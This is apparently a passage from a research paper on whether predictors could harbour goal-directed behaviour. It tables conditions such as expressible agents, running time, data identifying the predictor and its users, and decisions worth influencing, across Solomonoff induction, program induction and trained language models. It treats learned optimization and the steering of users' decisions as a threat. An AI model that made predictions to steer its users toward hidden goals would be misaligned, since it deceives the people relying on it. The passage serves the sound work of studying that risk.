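The table applies the conditions from the last section to ideal Solomonoff induction, its time-bounded version, the program-induction systems described there, and large language models, chosen as the most important trained networks. The first three rows concern simulated universes. The last row covers whether goal-directed prediction could arise without a simulated universe, as with Mikulik's reasoner or a learned optimizer. The entries for networks are inferences from their design and use.

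| Condition | Ideal Solomonoff induction | Time-bounded version | Program induction in use | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can express a universe with agents | Yes | Yes, if it fits the limits on length and memory | Some languages can | Not at any realistic size |
| Enough running time | Yes | Only with limits far beyond present computers | No | No, even with long reasoning in text |
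| Search could find it | Yes, every program has weight | Yes, every program within the limits has weight | No known route | No known route |
| Data that identify the predictor and its users | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | No | Yes, training text can describe both |
| Decisions worth influencing | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | No, in the published experiments | Yes, in some uses |
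| Goal-directed prediction without a simulated universe | Possible | Possible | Possible if a program contains a learned model | Possible through learned optimization |
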